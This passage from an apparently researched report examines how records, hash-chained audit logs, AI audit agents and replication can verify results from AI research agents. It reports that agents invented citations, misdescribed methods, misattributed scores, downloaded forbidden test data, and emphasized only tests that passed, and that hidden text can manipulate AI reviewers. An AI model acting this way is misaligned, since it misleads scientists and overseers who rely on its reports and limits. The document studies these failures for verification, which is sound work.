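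## What records should be kept, and what can they prove?

The dispute over the A-Lab's materials was partly about records. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, the published correction removed one compound that had leaked from the training data. A reviewer could have found that leak by checking a list of the training data, but not by taking another X-ray scan of the product.

Provenance is the recorded history of a result, from the sample and instrument to the published sentence. It can help a checker find where an error entered. It can also show whether anyone has altered a file since a given date, but it can't show that a tube's contents matched its label.

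### What a full record contains

| Part of the record | In the yeast experiment | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and reagents | Strain, batch of compound X, solvent, storage dates | An effect that belongs to one batch |
| Instrument files | The plate reader's own file and its calibration | Invented or edited readings |
| Robot actions | Commands, sensor readings and times | A transfer that failed |
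| Code and software | The exact version of the growth-rate script | A number that the script doesn't produce |
| Model decisions | Model version, prompts, settings, replies | An exclusion with no stated rule |
| Every analysis attempted | Crashed and non-significant runs too | P-hacking |
| Human interventions | Who changed what, and when | Unreported repairs to the design |

Human interventions are easy to forget. For example, one of GPT-5's recipes included a negative volume of water, and the design file would not show how Ginkgo's staff worked around the problem.

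Records of a model's decisions need more detail than an ordinary log, which can show that one step's output became the next step's input but not why an agent chose that step. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of research software, recommends recording the model's version, exact input, settings and any confidence estimate, as well as the decision rule and the action that followed. Suppose an agent repeats plate 7 because its Z′ score was 0.46 and the rule was to repeat any plate below 0.5. If the log shows that the agent did not repeat plate 9, which scored 0.44 and happened to support the agent's hypothesis, a checker has good reason to investigate.

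### From a sentence back to a well

Suppose a paper states that compound X slowed the growth of yeast by 24 percent. With a full record, a checker could trace that number as follows:

1. The results table gives average growth rates of 0.312 per hour with X and 0.410 without it, and 0.312 is 24 percent lower.
2. The 0.312 is the average of four wells: 0.305 (B3), 0.318 (B4), 0.309 (B5) and 0.316 (B6).
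3. In the plate reader's file, the density of B3 rises from 0.120 to 0.407 in four hours. The natural logarithm of 0.407/0.120, divided by four, is 0.305.
4. The plate map lists B3 as treated, and the robot's log shows a transfer into B3 from tube 417.
5. The inventory lists the contents of tube 417 as compound X, with its batch number, its solvent and the name of the person who dissolved it.

The records can be wrong or incomplete at any of these steps. For example, if the agent revised the plate map after the robot had finished, well B3 may be untreated even though the map lists it as treated.

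Laboratories need a common format for these links, or their software will describe them in incompatible ways. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published one called PROV. It has three basic categories. An entity is a physical or digital thing, such as tube 417 or the plate reader's file. An activity is something that happened, such as fitting a growth curve. An agent is anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) counts people, software and organisations as agents, so the word is much broader in PROV than in the rest of this report.

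| PROV relation | Entry for well B3 |
|---|---|
| Used | The curve fit used the plate reader's file |
| Was generated by | The growth rate of 0.305 was generated by the curve fit |
| Was associated with | The curve fit was associated with the AI agent |
| Acted on behalf of | The AI agent acted on behalf of the laboratory |
| Was derived from | The 24 percent was derived from the growth rate |

In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She uses the chart's provenance to trace it to a government dataset, a list of regions, and the employee who combined the two. She can then check whether the error was already in the data or arose when he combined them.

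In PROV, a corrected plate map is a new entity linked to the old one as a revision, so both versions stay in the record. PROV also has separate entries for a plan and the activity that followed it. That separation would have helped with Claude Fable 5's "41/41" completion check, which did not use the original plan.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents, so that a record can include their prompts, replies and decisions along with the rest of the workflow. But PROV is only a format, and a correctly formatted record can still be false, for example if it lists well B3 as filled by the robot when it wasn't.

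### The rules for drug makers

Regulated laboratories have had rules for electronic records since the 1990s. The main American regulation, *Part 11* (eCFR, 1997), requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail, which automatically logs every operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. Each electronic signature must belong to one person and show their name, the time of signing, and its meaning, such as review or approval. The regulation applies to records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, so it doesn't cover most exploratory research at universities.

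The European rule for medicine manufacturers is looser on this point. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) asks for a documented reason whenever someone changes or deletes important data, but it lets manufacturers decide from a risk assessment whether to build an audit trail. A much stricter 2025 draft revision, which the consultancy Part 11 Solutions reproduces in *EU Draft Annex 11*, would require the software to log who changed what, when and why, with the old and new values, at the moment of the change. No user could edit the log. Only an administrator with no role in the manufacturing work could switch it off, and the log would record that. GMP Publishing's *EMA New Plans for the EU GMP Guide* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the planned date for the revision.

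Most of this would suit a laboratory run by agents, but the draft was written for human users. Its audit trail covers "manual user interactions", which may not include changes an agent makes to a file through another program. The draft also bans shared accounts for anyone who can change data. A laboratory that lets an agent work under a scientist's login would break that rule, and nobody could later tell the agent's edits from the scientist's.

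A companion draft, Annex 22, would keep large language models out of critical manufacturing uses. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In that article, a compliance consultant describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing faults. Staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. But when they sorted several months of ratings by site, they found that one site had never received a "high". The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. Checking ratings one at a time would probably not have caught this, which is a good reason to keep records that people can search and sort.

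### How a log can reveal tampering

An audit trail is weak evidence if someone can change it undetected. Hash functions make changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small edit almost certainly changes it. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the entries up to that point.

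Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. The toy hash starts at zero. For each entry, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new growth rate in thousandths, and keep the last two digits. B3 gives 7 × 0 + 305 = 305, so its hash is 05. B4 gives 7 × 5 + 318 = 353, so its hash is 53.

Now suppose that someone later changes B4 from 0.318 to 0.281, which would raise the reported effect of X from 24 to 26 percent.

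| Entry | Growth rate | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 0.305 | 05 | 05 |
| B4 | 0.318, changed to 0.281 | 53 | 16 |
| B5 | 0.309 | 80 | 21 |
| B6 | 0.316 | 76 | 63 |

If the forger doesn't change the stored hashes, the entry for B4 no longer matches its hash, 53. If the forger recalculates every later hash, the log becomes consistent again but ends in 63 instead of 76. A checker will then notice the forgery only if they kept a copy of the 76.

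The toy function also has an obvious flaw, because lowering B4 by exactly 0.100 would leave every hash unchanged. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77 possible outputs, and its designers intended that finding two inputs with the same output would be infeasible.

The last hash therefore needs to be stored where the log's keeper cannot change it. The laboratory can send it to an outside timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result without seeing the data. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, explain that the certificate lets anyone verify that a document existed in its current form at the stated time. A company called Surety has used their method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows one of its hashes printed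 in the *New York Times*. To change records made before that hash, a forger would also have to change the printed copies of the newspaper.

Timestamps are well suited to preregistration, since they can show that an agent's plan existed before the robot started. But an agent could timestamp twenty different plans and reveal only the one that worked. To prevent this, the laboratory could put every plan in a single numbered log, so that the other nineteen would be visible. If the laboratory sends out a hash of the log only once a day, a forger has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

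A hash can also reveal its input if the input is easy to guess. A growth rate between 0.000 and 0.999 has only a thousand possible values, so anyone could hash them all to find the match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided that the laboratory keeps the number.

### What research systems release

Few current systems release a nearly complete record. The table gives more detailed counts from Ding and colleagues' survey of 24 systems.

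| Disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or traces | 9 (38%) |

Raw files and traces matter even more in a wet lab than in the computational research that the survey mostly covers. Reusing a program's seed, the number that starts its random choices, can reproduce a run. A yeast experiment has no equivalent, so nobody can regenerate the original growth curves if they are missing.

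Only five of the 24 systems came from neighbouring fields such as chemistry and materials science, and just one of those five had released seeds or traces. Five systems are too few to support any conclusion about biology. The figure for code may also overstate how much is usable, because Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still ran. A second person recoded ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90 percent of the labels for released material, but on only 60 percent of those for result selection. This is a rough check of the counts' reliability, because the second coder had read only the abstracts.

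Good records and good evidence do not always go together. The survey found only one system, a materials platform called CAMEO, that used an outside check to decide each next step. The check was physical measurement, but CAMEO's developers had released no code, prompts, seeds or traces.

### Google's Chain-of-Evidence

Google's Chain-of-Evidence framework, described in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), requires every claim in a research agent's paper to lead back to a source. A citation must lead to a real publication that fits its description, a number to a recorded output, a method to the code that carries it out, and a conclusion to the claims that support it.

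The team built a research system, ScientistOne, to meet this standard. It then audited 75 papers, 15 each from ScientistOne and four other systems, using four checks:

- Score verification reruns the submitted code and compares the score with the one in the paper.
- Specification violation looks for code that breaks the task's rules, for instance by containing typed-in answers.
- Reference verification looks up every cited work in scholarly databases.
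- Method-code alignment compares the paper's description of its method with the code.

Language models judged by majority vote whether rules were broken and whether the method matched the code. People confirmed every problem that the first three checks flagged, as well as a sample of the verdicts on methods.

| System | Score reproduced | Broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
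|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The results for references are the most useful. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory, and 21 percent of DeepScientist's references and 9 percent of AI-Researcher's did not exist. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 took their references from database searches and invented none. The searches are probably the reason, since these two systems have little else in common. Three of AutoResearchClaw's references were counted as invented, but all three were the same real paper under an informal title, which came from a list its makers had compiled by hand.

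Some of the other failures are weaker evidence of dishonesty. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed in the rerun because helper files were missing. Meng and colleagues blame most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking on a poor fit between the system and the tasks, and advise leaving it out of comparisons on rules and methods. But some of its wrong scores were misattributed, an error that good records expose. One of its papers reported 25.39 when the submitted code had scored 22.79, and the team traced the higher number to a different experiment in the system's files.

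Google wrote the standard, built the winner and adapted the four rivals to the tasks, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. All five tasks also came from computer engineering; one, for example, was to move data cheaply between cloud services.

Even ScientistOne once misdescribed a method, claiming to have built a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model when its code followed a fixed routing procedure and never called a language model. Google's later summary, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives that phrase as an example of what the rival systems wrote, but the paper's account of the audit attributes it to ScientistOne.

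As it writes, ScientistOne also attaches to each number a pointer to the line of the experimental log it came from. Software confirmed 627 of 639 numbers this way, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. The test accepts any value within 5 percent of the logged one, so a paper could report 0.312 when the log had 0.325. Unlike the claim-to-evidence checker described earlier, it compares only the values, so a pointer to the wrong experiment could pass. ScientistOne also strips the pointers from the finished paper, so a reader would need the draft as well to trace the numbers.

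A biology laboratory could adopt most of this, but rerunning its code would check only the analysis, not the yeast experiment that produced the data.

### What an accurate log cannot prove

A laboratory should keep some of each important sample as well as its files, because the files can't prove what a tube contained. If someone fills tube 417 from the wrong bottle, so that it holds only solvent, the robot will still scan the barcode, transfer the liquid and record the readings correctly. Every hash will match, and the timestamp certificate will prove that nobody has altered the label, but only a test of the liquid would reveal that the label is wrong.

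The log is also weaker evidence if the agent can edit it or change the plate reader's files before they are hashed. It is safer for the instrument to send its file straight to storage that the agent can read but not change, where separate software hashes it on arrival. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want provenance enforced when data is captured. Meng and Pfister report that ScientistOne keeps its raw scores in a read-only record.

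The list of attempted analyses needs the same protection, because an agent that compiles its own list can leave out the failures. Separate logging software won't help if the agent can copy the data to another computer and analyse it there. The laboratory would have to keep the data inside the system that does the logging.

An agent's written reasoning is harder to use as evidence, even if nobody has altered it. An agent might write that it dropped well B4 because of an air bubble when it actually did so because of the p-value. An image of the well could show whether there was a bubble, but not whether the bubble was the reason. A checker could remove the p-value from the input, run the same model on it many times, and see whether it still drops B4. That test requires the exact prompt, settings and model version, and it becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the model.

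Video takes up far more storage than text logs. One camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day, or nearly 10 terabytes over a six-month project like OpenAI and Ginkgo's. A laboratory that stores video of every run, as VERID does, may have to decide how long to keep it.

Some records can't be made public. Patients' genetic data can identify them even without their names, a company's failed recipes may be worth a lot to a competitor, and some biological methods would be dangerous to publish. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that AI systems at different institutions can collaborate less because they lack a safe, compliant way to share what they learn from sensitive or proprietary data. A partial solution is to publish the hashes and let an independent auditor inspect the files in confidence. The hashes would show that the auditor saw the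 original files, but everyone else would still have to trust the auditor's judgment.

Someone also has to read the records. The draft of Annex 11 says that reviewing every entry in an audit trail may not be effective, and recommends concentrating on the riskiest entries. It also says that reviewers should not have been directly involved in the work. Even a selective review could take a person days if the agent writes as much code as Kosmos.

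## Can AI systems check the work of other agents?

Mitchener and colleagues report that an average Kosmos run includes 166 separate data-analysis tasks. A scientist who spent half an hour checking each one would need about two working weeks. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had agents work on theory in optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had material for 45 possible papers and eight proposed experimental programmes. One person who spent three days checking each paper and programme would need more than seven months.

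An audit agent, an AI system that checks another agent's records for errors, could do much of this reading. Current audit agents are good at finding where a report doesn't match the records, but there is much less evidence that they can judge whether the research was sound. So far, they have been tested only on computational research.

### How an audit agent works

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that analyses data in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. A director agent splits each round into tasks, such as fitting a model or searching the literature. After each task, the software saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far and the draft report. It also keeps every version of the code, labelled with the round and task that produced it.

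The audit agent takes no part in the research. It can search and read the files but cannot edit them. If a yeast report covered only seven of eight cultures, a scientist could ask what happened to the eighth, and the auditor would look for the line of code that dropped it and any reason the research agent gave at the time. Another version can also run code, which it saves in a separate folder, so it can repeat an analysis or try a different one without changing the original.

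### 50 claims, half of them false

Queen and colleagues tested the auditor on DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent, which had each built a program to classify variable stars. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and falsified 25, for instance by raising a score or deleting a caveat. They did this five times with different sets of 25. The auditor, running on GPT-5.6-Sol, then used each system's records to label every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

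The auditor's score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall (the share of false claims that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 25 of 50 claims are false, and an auditor flags 24 of them plus one true claim. It has made two mistakes, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.96. On DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor's F1 was 0.965, close to the score in this example.

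Without the records, the same auditor scored 0.27 on DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.14 on Kosmos's and 0.32 on the coding agent's. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the false claims. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* also found that auditors did far better with logs and code than with the paper alone. It recommends that journals require both for any paper written by an AI system.

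The auditor did worse on the other two systems' records than on DiscoveryAgent's, and weaker auditors fell further behind. One falsified Kosmos claim gave data coverage as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3 percent. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the true value was in a separate file that the obvious summary pointed to. In the coding agent's case, all three auditors failed to notice that a warning had been deleted. The warning said that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to score it. The evidence for this was in the records, but scattered across separate experiments.

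Queen and colleagues designed both the record format and the test, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison. DiscoveryAgent still led after they adjusted for language models' ratings of how hard each false claim was to spot.

The 0.965 would also be lower for an ordinary report, where far fewer than half the claims are false. Suppose an auditor flags 96 percent of false claims and 4 percent of true ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, it would flag 48 false claims and 38 true ones, so nearly half the claims it flagged would be true.

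### Eight reviewers and 36 errors

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an auditor helps people find errors. They inserted 36 errors into an agent-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and the code but were not allowed to use AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and the audit agent.

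| | Paper and code only | With the audit agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 | 14 |
| Reported findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) | 9 |

The paper reports a 14-fold gain in the number of inserted errors each person found and a nine-fold gain in the share of reported findings that matched an inserted error. The second gain is smaller because people with the auditor also reported more findings, an average of 8.25 each compared with 5.25 for people without it.

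Both ratios depend on the unaided group having found only one inserted error. If that group had found two, the 14-fold gain would have been seven-fold. The ban on AI tools also means the study cannot show whether the audit agent is better than an ordinary chatbot with access to the code. The findings that matched no inserted error were not necessarily false alarms, since an agent-written paper may contain other errors.

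Even with the auditor, people found fewer than one in ten of the inserted errors. One likely reason is that they had to decide what to ask about, whereas in the star experiment the auditor judged every claim on a numbered list. A laboratory would probably do better to have the auditor work through such a list before people ask their own questions.

### Errors that nobody planted

Audits also found real errors. In the protein project, DiscoveryAgent was supposed to predict results that it had not seen. An audit agent traced some of the stored predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The team went back to the checkpoint at the end of round 5, tightened the restrictions and ran the later rounds again. Kosmos had also retrieved the answers during this task, so the team left it out of the comparison.

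In another case, a study of genes in immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with *CD* counted as one family. An audit after the run found this error, which undermined the conclusion of that round. Finding it required a person or model that knew what a paralog is. Checking the report against the code would not have been enough, because the code did exactly what the agent intended.

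In the same study, DiscoveryAgent had linked a class of highly connected genes to several measures of suitability as a drug target. The team used audit agents to repeat the analysis, adjusting for how thoroughly scientists had annotated each gene. Only the link to small-molecule drugs remained.

### Are planted errors too easy?

Errors that a language model inserts may be easier to find than natural ones. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of inserted errors, reports that models sometimes produced superficial or stylistic mistakes until their instructions ruled these out. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested one AI reviewer on both kinds of error. The reviewer caught more than 70 percent of the most serious contradictions inserted into AI conference papers. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors, it caught 16 or 26 percent, depending on how closely its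 criticism had to match the stated reason. Part of the drop may be because the reviewer was built for machine learning, while the withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics.

Queen and colleagues removed the easiest errors before their human study, which partly answers the objection. But the errors they inserted made the paper disagree with the code or logs. The paralog mistake caused no such disagreement, so an auditor could score perfectly on their tests and still miss every mistake like it.

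How much a checker finds also depends heavily on the model and its instructions, so a statement that an AI system checked the work means very little unless it gives both. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 papers and tested 12 AI reviewers, which were given the papers but no research logs. When asked in one sentence to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found about 60 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 percent.

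The coding agent Claude Code found 29 percent of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 61 percent with detailed instructions. It wrote 21 longer scripts to check calculations under the detailed instructions and none under the one-sentence request. It never fetched a cited paper, although it could have, and found only 27 percent of the citation errors. Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, is required to fetch the cited papers and found 47 percent of the citation errors. A laboratory that wants a particular check should therefore require it.

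False alarms were fairly rare overall, except among mathematical objections. On papers with no inserted errors, 30 percent of the mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67 percent of those to machine-learning papers were false. An AI reviewer can also find errors but fail to report them. In *ProReviewer* (2026), some appeared in the reviewer's log but not in its final review.

In the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, human reviewers caught only about 25 to 33 percent of the flaws that researchers had planted. The best AI reviewers probably already find more errors of the kinds that researchers plant, though the comparison is rough because the human and AI reviewers were tested on different papers and errors.

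### Nine judges with about two votes

If one auditor misses 30 percent of errors, nine independent auditors would all miss about 2 in 100,000 errors. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes. With the same 30 percent miss rate, two independent auditors would both miss 9 percent of errors.

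It helps to have one developer's models check work by another's. In the star experiment, Claude models inserted the errors and GPT-5.6 models looked for them. Gusev and Bernal Neira also paired models from different developers in this way, but they say that it only reduces the overlap in the errors the models miss. Checks that use no language model, such as rerunning the code, miss different errors and so add more than a second model does.

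AI judges can also be too lenient. A member of Zubeldia's team checked 132 of the AI panel's verdicts on a single paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error and the human had not. The team found no sign that judges favoured reviewers built on their own developer's models. In earlier studies, however, models preferred their own output, and there was a hint of favouritism when two judges graded the same submissions in *Into the Unknown*. The team's test could not detect a bias that all the judges shared, such as a preference for a certain style of prose.

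Text hidden in a paper can manipulate an AI reviewer, and Teo and colleagues confirmed that the weakness persists. An auditor may be more vulnerable, because the agent it is checking wrote most of what it reads. Ordinary arguments can also change an auditor's findings. In the human study, one participant cited a figure in the paper to dispute an error the auditor had flagged. The auditor correctly withdrew the charge, but a bad argument might also persuade an auditor.

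### When people stop looking

People may check less carefully once a tool has found nothing wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that if careers depended on how much people reviewed, reviewers would be tempted to approve more than they could read, since a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the work. They did not measure this, and the human study could not test it because all eight participants had been told to look for errors. A better test would be to give reviewers a flawed report that an auditor had passed, tell only some of them the verdict, and see whether those reviewers found fewer errors.

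Several developers give similar warnings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cautions against reporting the share of errors an auditor finds without also reporting its false-alarm rate, and against treating a provenance check as proof that a result is right. Zubeldia and colleagues worry that a tool that is strong on one type of error and weak on another could create false confidence. For example, people may trust a reviewer's citation checks too much because it reliably catches arithmetic slips.

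Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models change. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if experts check 100 accepted claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

### What the records can settle

| Question about the yeast report | What an auditor can learn from the records | What needs an experiment |
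|---|---|---|
| Does X slow growth by 24 percent? | Whether the figure follows from the plate reader's files | Whether new cultures give a similar figure |
| Did the solvent cause the slowdown? | Whether the untreated cultures were meant to get solvent or water | How much the solvent alone slows growth |
| Does X block the enzyme? | Whether any experiment in the report tested this | Whether the enzyme still works when X is present |

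An auditor can show that a conclusion lacks support without knowing whether it is true. In the immune-cell study, audit agents confirmed that the highly connected genes were more often linked to autoimmune disease. The team then picked four little-studied genes for follow-up, but it is not yet known whether they contribute to disease.

Even the middle column is partly unproven. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls, novelty, significance and the adequacy of the experiments out of their benchmark because these are hard to score and often have no agreed right answer. Their results therefore don't show whether an AI reviewer would notice that the untreated yeast got water.

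### Which decisions stay with people

Queen and colleagues leave experts to direct the research and to check biological assumptions and the most important analyses, because of problems they saw with DiscoveryAgent. The biologist who worked with the agent had to rewrite many of its hypotheses before they addressed a meaningful biological question. The agent also tended to run many statistical tests and emphasize the ones that passed. An economist had to keep steering it away from causal claims that the data could not support. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes another research system, says that nobody should act on that system's biomedical results without expert review and independent validation.

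Gusev and Bernal Neira are less sure that people will remain the better judges. They want each field to decide which kinds of results it will accept based on an agent's review, and to revise that decision when measurements show that agents review as well as people do. They would demand more evidence where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, and they accept that a field may keep people involved so that it understands and controls its own direction. They also leave responsibility for acting on a review with a person or an institution, because an agent has no reputation to lose.

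## Who should repeat the experiments, and which ones first?

An audit agent can show that a yeast report matches its records, but someone still has to grow new yeast to find out whether the result holds. Ideally, that person shares very little with the original laboratory. Laboratories can repeat only a small fraction of what agents report, so they should usually start with results that someone is about to act on.

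### What a repeat can share with the original

A replication is more independent when there are fewer ways for an error in the original experiment to carry over into the new one. Few replications are fully independent, so it is worth checking what the two experiments have in common.

| Shared item | Error that can carry over | Way to remove the link |
|---|---|---|
| People | A handling habit, or hope for a certain result | A different team that doesn't know which samples are treated |
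| AI model | The same misreading of a paper | Another developer's model, or a person |
| Code | A bug in the growth-rate script | A new analysis from the raw data |
| Protocol | A control without the solvent | A protocol that the second team writes itself |
| Reagents | A contaminated batch | A new batch, preferably from another supplier |
| Cell line | A mislabelled flask | Fresh cells with a confirmed identity |
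| Instrument | Calibration drift | A machine from another maker |
| Funding | Pressure to bury a failure | A sponsor with no stake, and a prior agreement to publish |

Suppose the agent's batch of compound X contains a toxic impurity from the factory. The robot runs the yeast experiment three times with that batch and measures slowdowns of 24, 23 and 25 percent. The controls behave normally because they contain no X, and the robot's measurements are accurate. A second laboratory then buys X from another supplier and finds no slowdown.

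Repeating a test on the same batch adds little evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1 in 10 of the compounds tested really slows growth, the test has 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate, and 1 batch in 20 contains an impurity that always slows growth. After one positive result, the chance that the compound works is 48 percent. A second positive result raises it to 88 percent if the laboratory used a new batch, but only to 58 percent if it used the same one. A third positive result from the same batch lowers it to 54 percent, because an impure batch gives a positive result every time, while a pure batch of a working compound does so only four times in five.

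King warns that a shared software defect may lead several laboratories to reproduce the same artefact, so he wants independent repeats to vary the equipment, the location and how each step is done.

But if a repeat with new people, reagents and cells fails, nobody can tell which change mattered. *Replication Prize*, a competition page from the US National Institutes of Health, presents changing only the people as a way to find out whether the original methods were poorly described. A laboratory that mainly wants to know whether to trust a claim could instead change as much as possible and, if the result disappears, bring back the original reagents, cells and equipment one at a time. Amgen's scientists did something similar when they exchanged reagents with authors whose findings they could not confirm.

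### Eve's test of the breast cancer literature

Eve, the successor to the robot Adam, has already tested other people's published claims. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, began with 12,260 papers on breast cancer. Their software looked for trigger words such as "inhibits" and extracted about 35,925 statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene. The team kept statements in which the gene was known to matter in breast cancer and the drug was easy to buy, then narrowed these to 74 statements about cancer treatments and common dietary supplements. One was that doxorubicin lowers the activity of the gene *EGFR*.

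Two teams tested the statements months apart, in the same laboratory and with the same robot. They exposed two lines of breast cancer cells, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231, to each drug for 24 hours, then measured the gene's activity. They judged the result by comparing how many replicates showed a rise in activity with how many showed a fall. If activity falls in all six replicates, for instance, the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

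| Label | What counted | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant change, in either direction, for at least one team in one cell line | 43 of 74 |
| Reproducible | A change in the published direction, in the cell line that the paper used | 6 |
| Robust | A change in the published direction, in a different cell line | 16 |

The team counted one statement as both reproducible and robust, so 21 different statements held up, or 28 percent of the 74. That statement, which has the strongest support, is that the cancer drug vorinostat lowers the activity of *CCND1*, a gene that helps control cell division. Both teams found this effect in both cell lines.

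The 43 repeatable results are weaker evidence than they seem, because chance alone could account for as many as 14 of them. With two teams and two cell lines, each statement had up to four chances to reach significance. Both teams found a significant change in the same cell line for only two statements, one of which was the vorinostat result. For the other, the software had extracted a rise in the activity of the gene for p53, but the activity fell, and the paper described a different version of the gene's product.

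Many of the changes also went in the opposite direction to the one the paper reported. Where human readers could identify the reported direction, the published results matched it for 21 statements and contradicted it for 12, excluding three unclear cases. If the directions were random, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in six. Eve's results are therefore weaker evidence about the literature than they appear from the headline numbers.

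They don't refute the papers either. Roper and colleagues point out that cell lines change over time and differ between laboratories, and that their own results could be wrong. The team also assumed that when a paper reported more of a protein, its gene was more active, which isn't always true.

The 74 tests took about 18 months. At that pace, testing the remaining statements would take more than 700 years. The team estimates that a more automated laboratory could do it in five years for about $10 million, or $278 per statement. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology cost $52,574 per completed paper, but as the team acknowledges, that paid for repeating a paper's main results by hand and corresponding with its authors.

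### What cloud laboratories can repeat

Eve's teams used a standard experiment for every statement partly because published protocols are often too vague for a robot to follow. With a machine-readable protocol, a second laboratory could run the same experiment without guessing how many hours "overnight" means. Some differences will remain, because one machine may mix a sample by shaking it and another by drawing it in and out of a pipette.

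A cloud laboratory makes it even easier to repeat an experiment, because the second team can send a file instead of buying equipment. But if every laboratory in a network runs the same file on the same make of robot with reagents from the same supplier, the repeats are less independent, and all of them may reproduce the same error.

The United States is now building such networks. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $380 million to 20 teams for a four-year network of AI-programmable cloud laboratories, in fields including biology, chemistry and materials science. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding about $20 million for work including open data and reproducibility. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes a related project to build AI tools that let autonomous laboratories work together.

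The Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR) comes closer to replication. The US health department announced it in *ARPA-H Launches New Program to Deliver Rigorous, Gold-Standard Research Faster* (2026). According to ARPA-H's *Program and Technical Description*, an AI system would design experiments, and a marketplace of approved laboratories would run them from protocols that any qualified laboratory could follow. All these programmes aim mainly at new research. As of early December 2026, we had found no large programme that uses agents or robots mainly to repeat published biology experiments.

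Cloud laboratories cannot yet repeat much of biology. King considers them a poor fit for experiments that need custom equipment, constant improvisation or an expert's hands, and some samples spoil in transit or face legal restrictions. Animal studies are largely out of reach too, but NIH has funded replications of some with contract laboratories, including studies of mice with Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, and of mouse models of dystonia, a movement disorder.

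Some experiments are slow no matter who runs them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives the example of a drought-resistant crop, which researchers have to grow for one or more seasons in different climates. Similarly, a culture that needs weeks to mature will occupy an incubator for weeks, whether a robot or a person runs the experiment.

Even skilled people often cannot finish repeating an experiment. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes what happened to 11 of the 29 cancer papers for which the project had published replication plans. Work on four stopped before it gave any results, and work on the other seven gave only partial results, often because of ordinary technical problems. A robot with a precise protocol might have avoided some of these problems, but it would also fail if a cell line did not grow.

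### How large a repeat has to be

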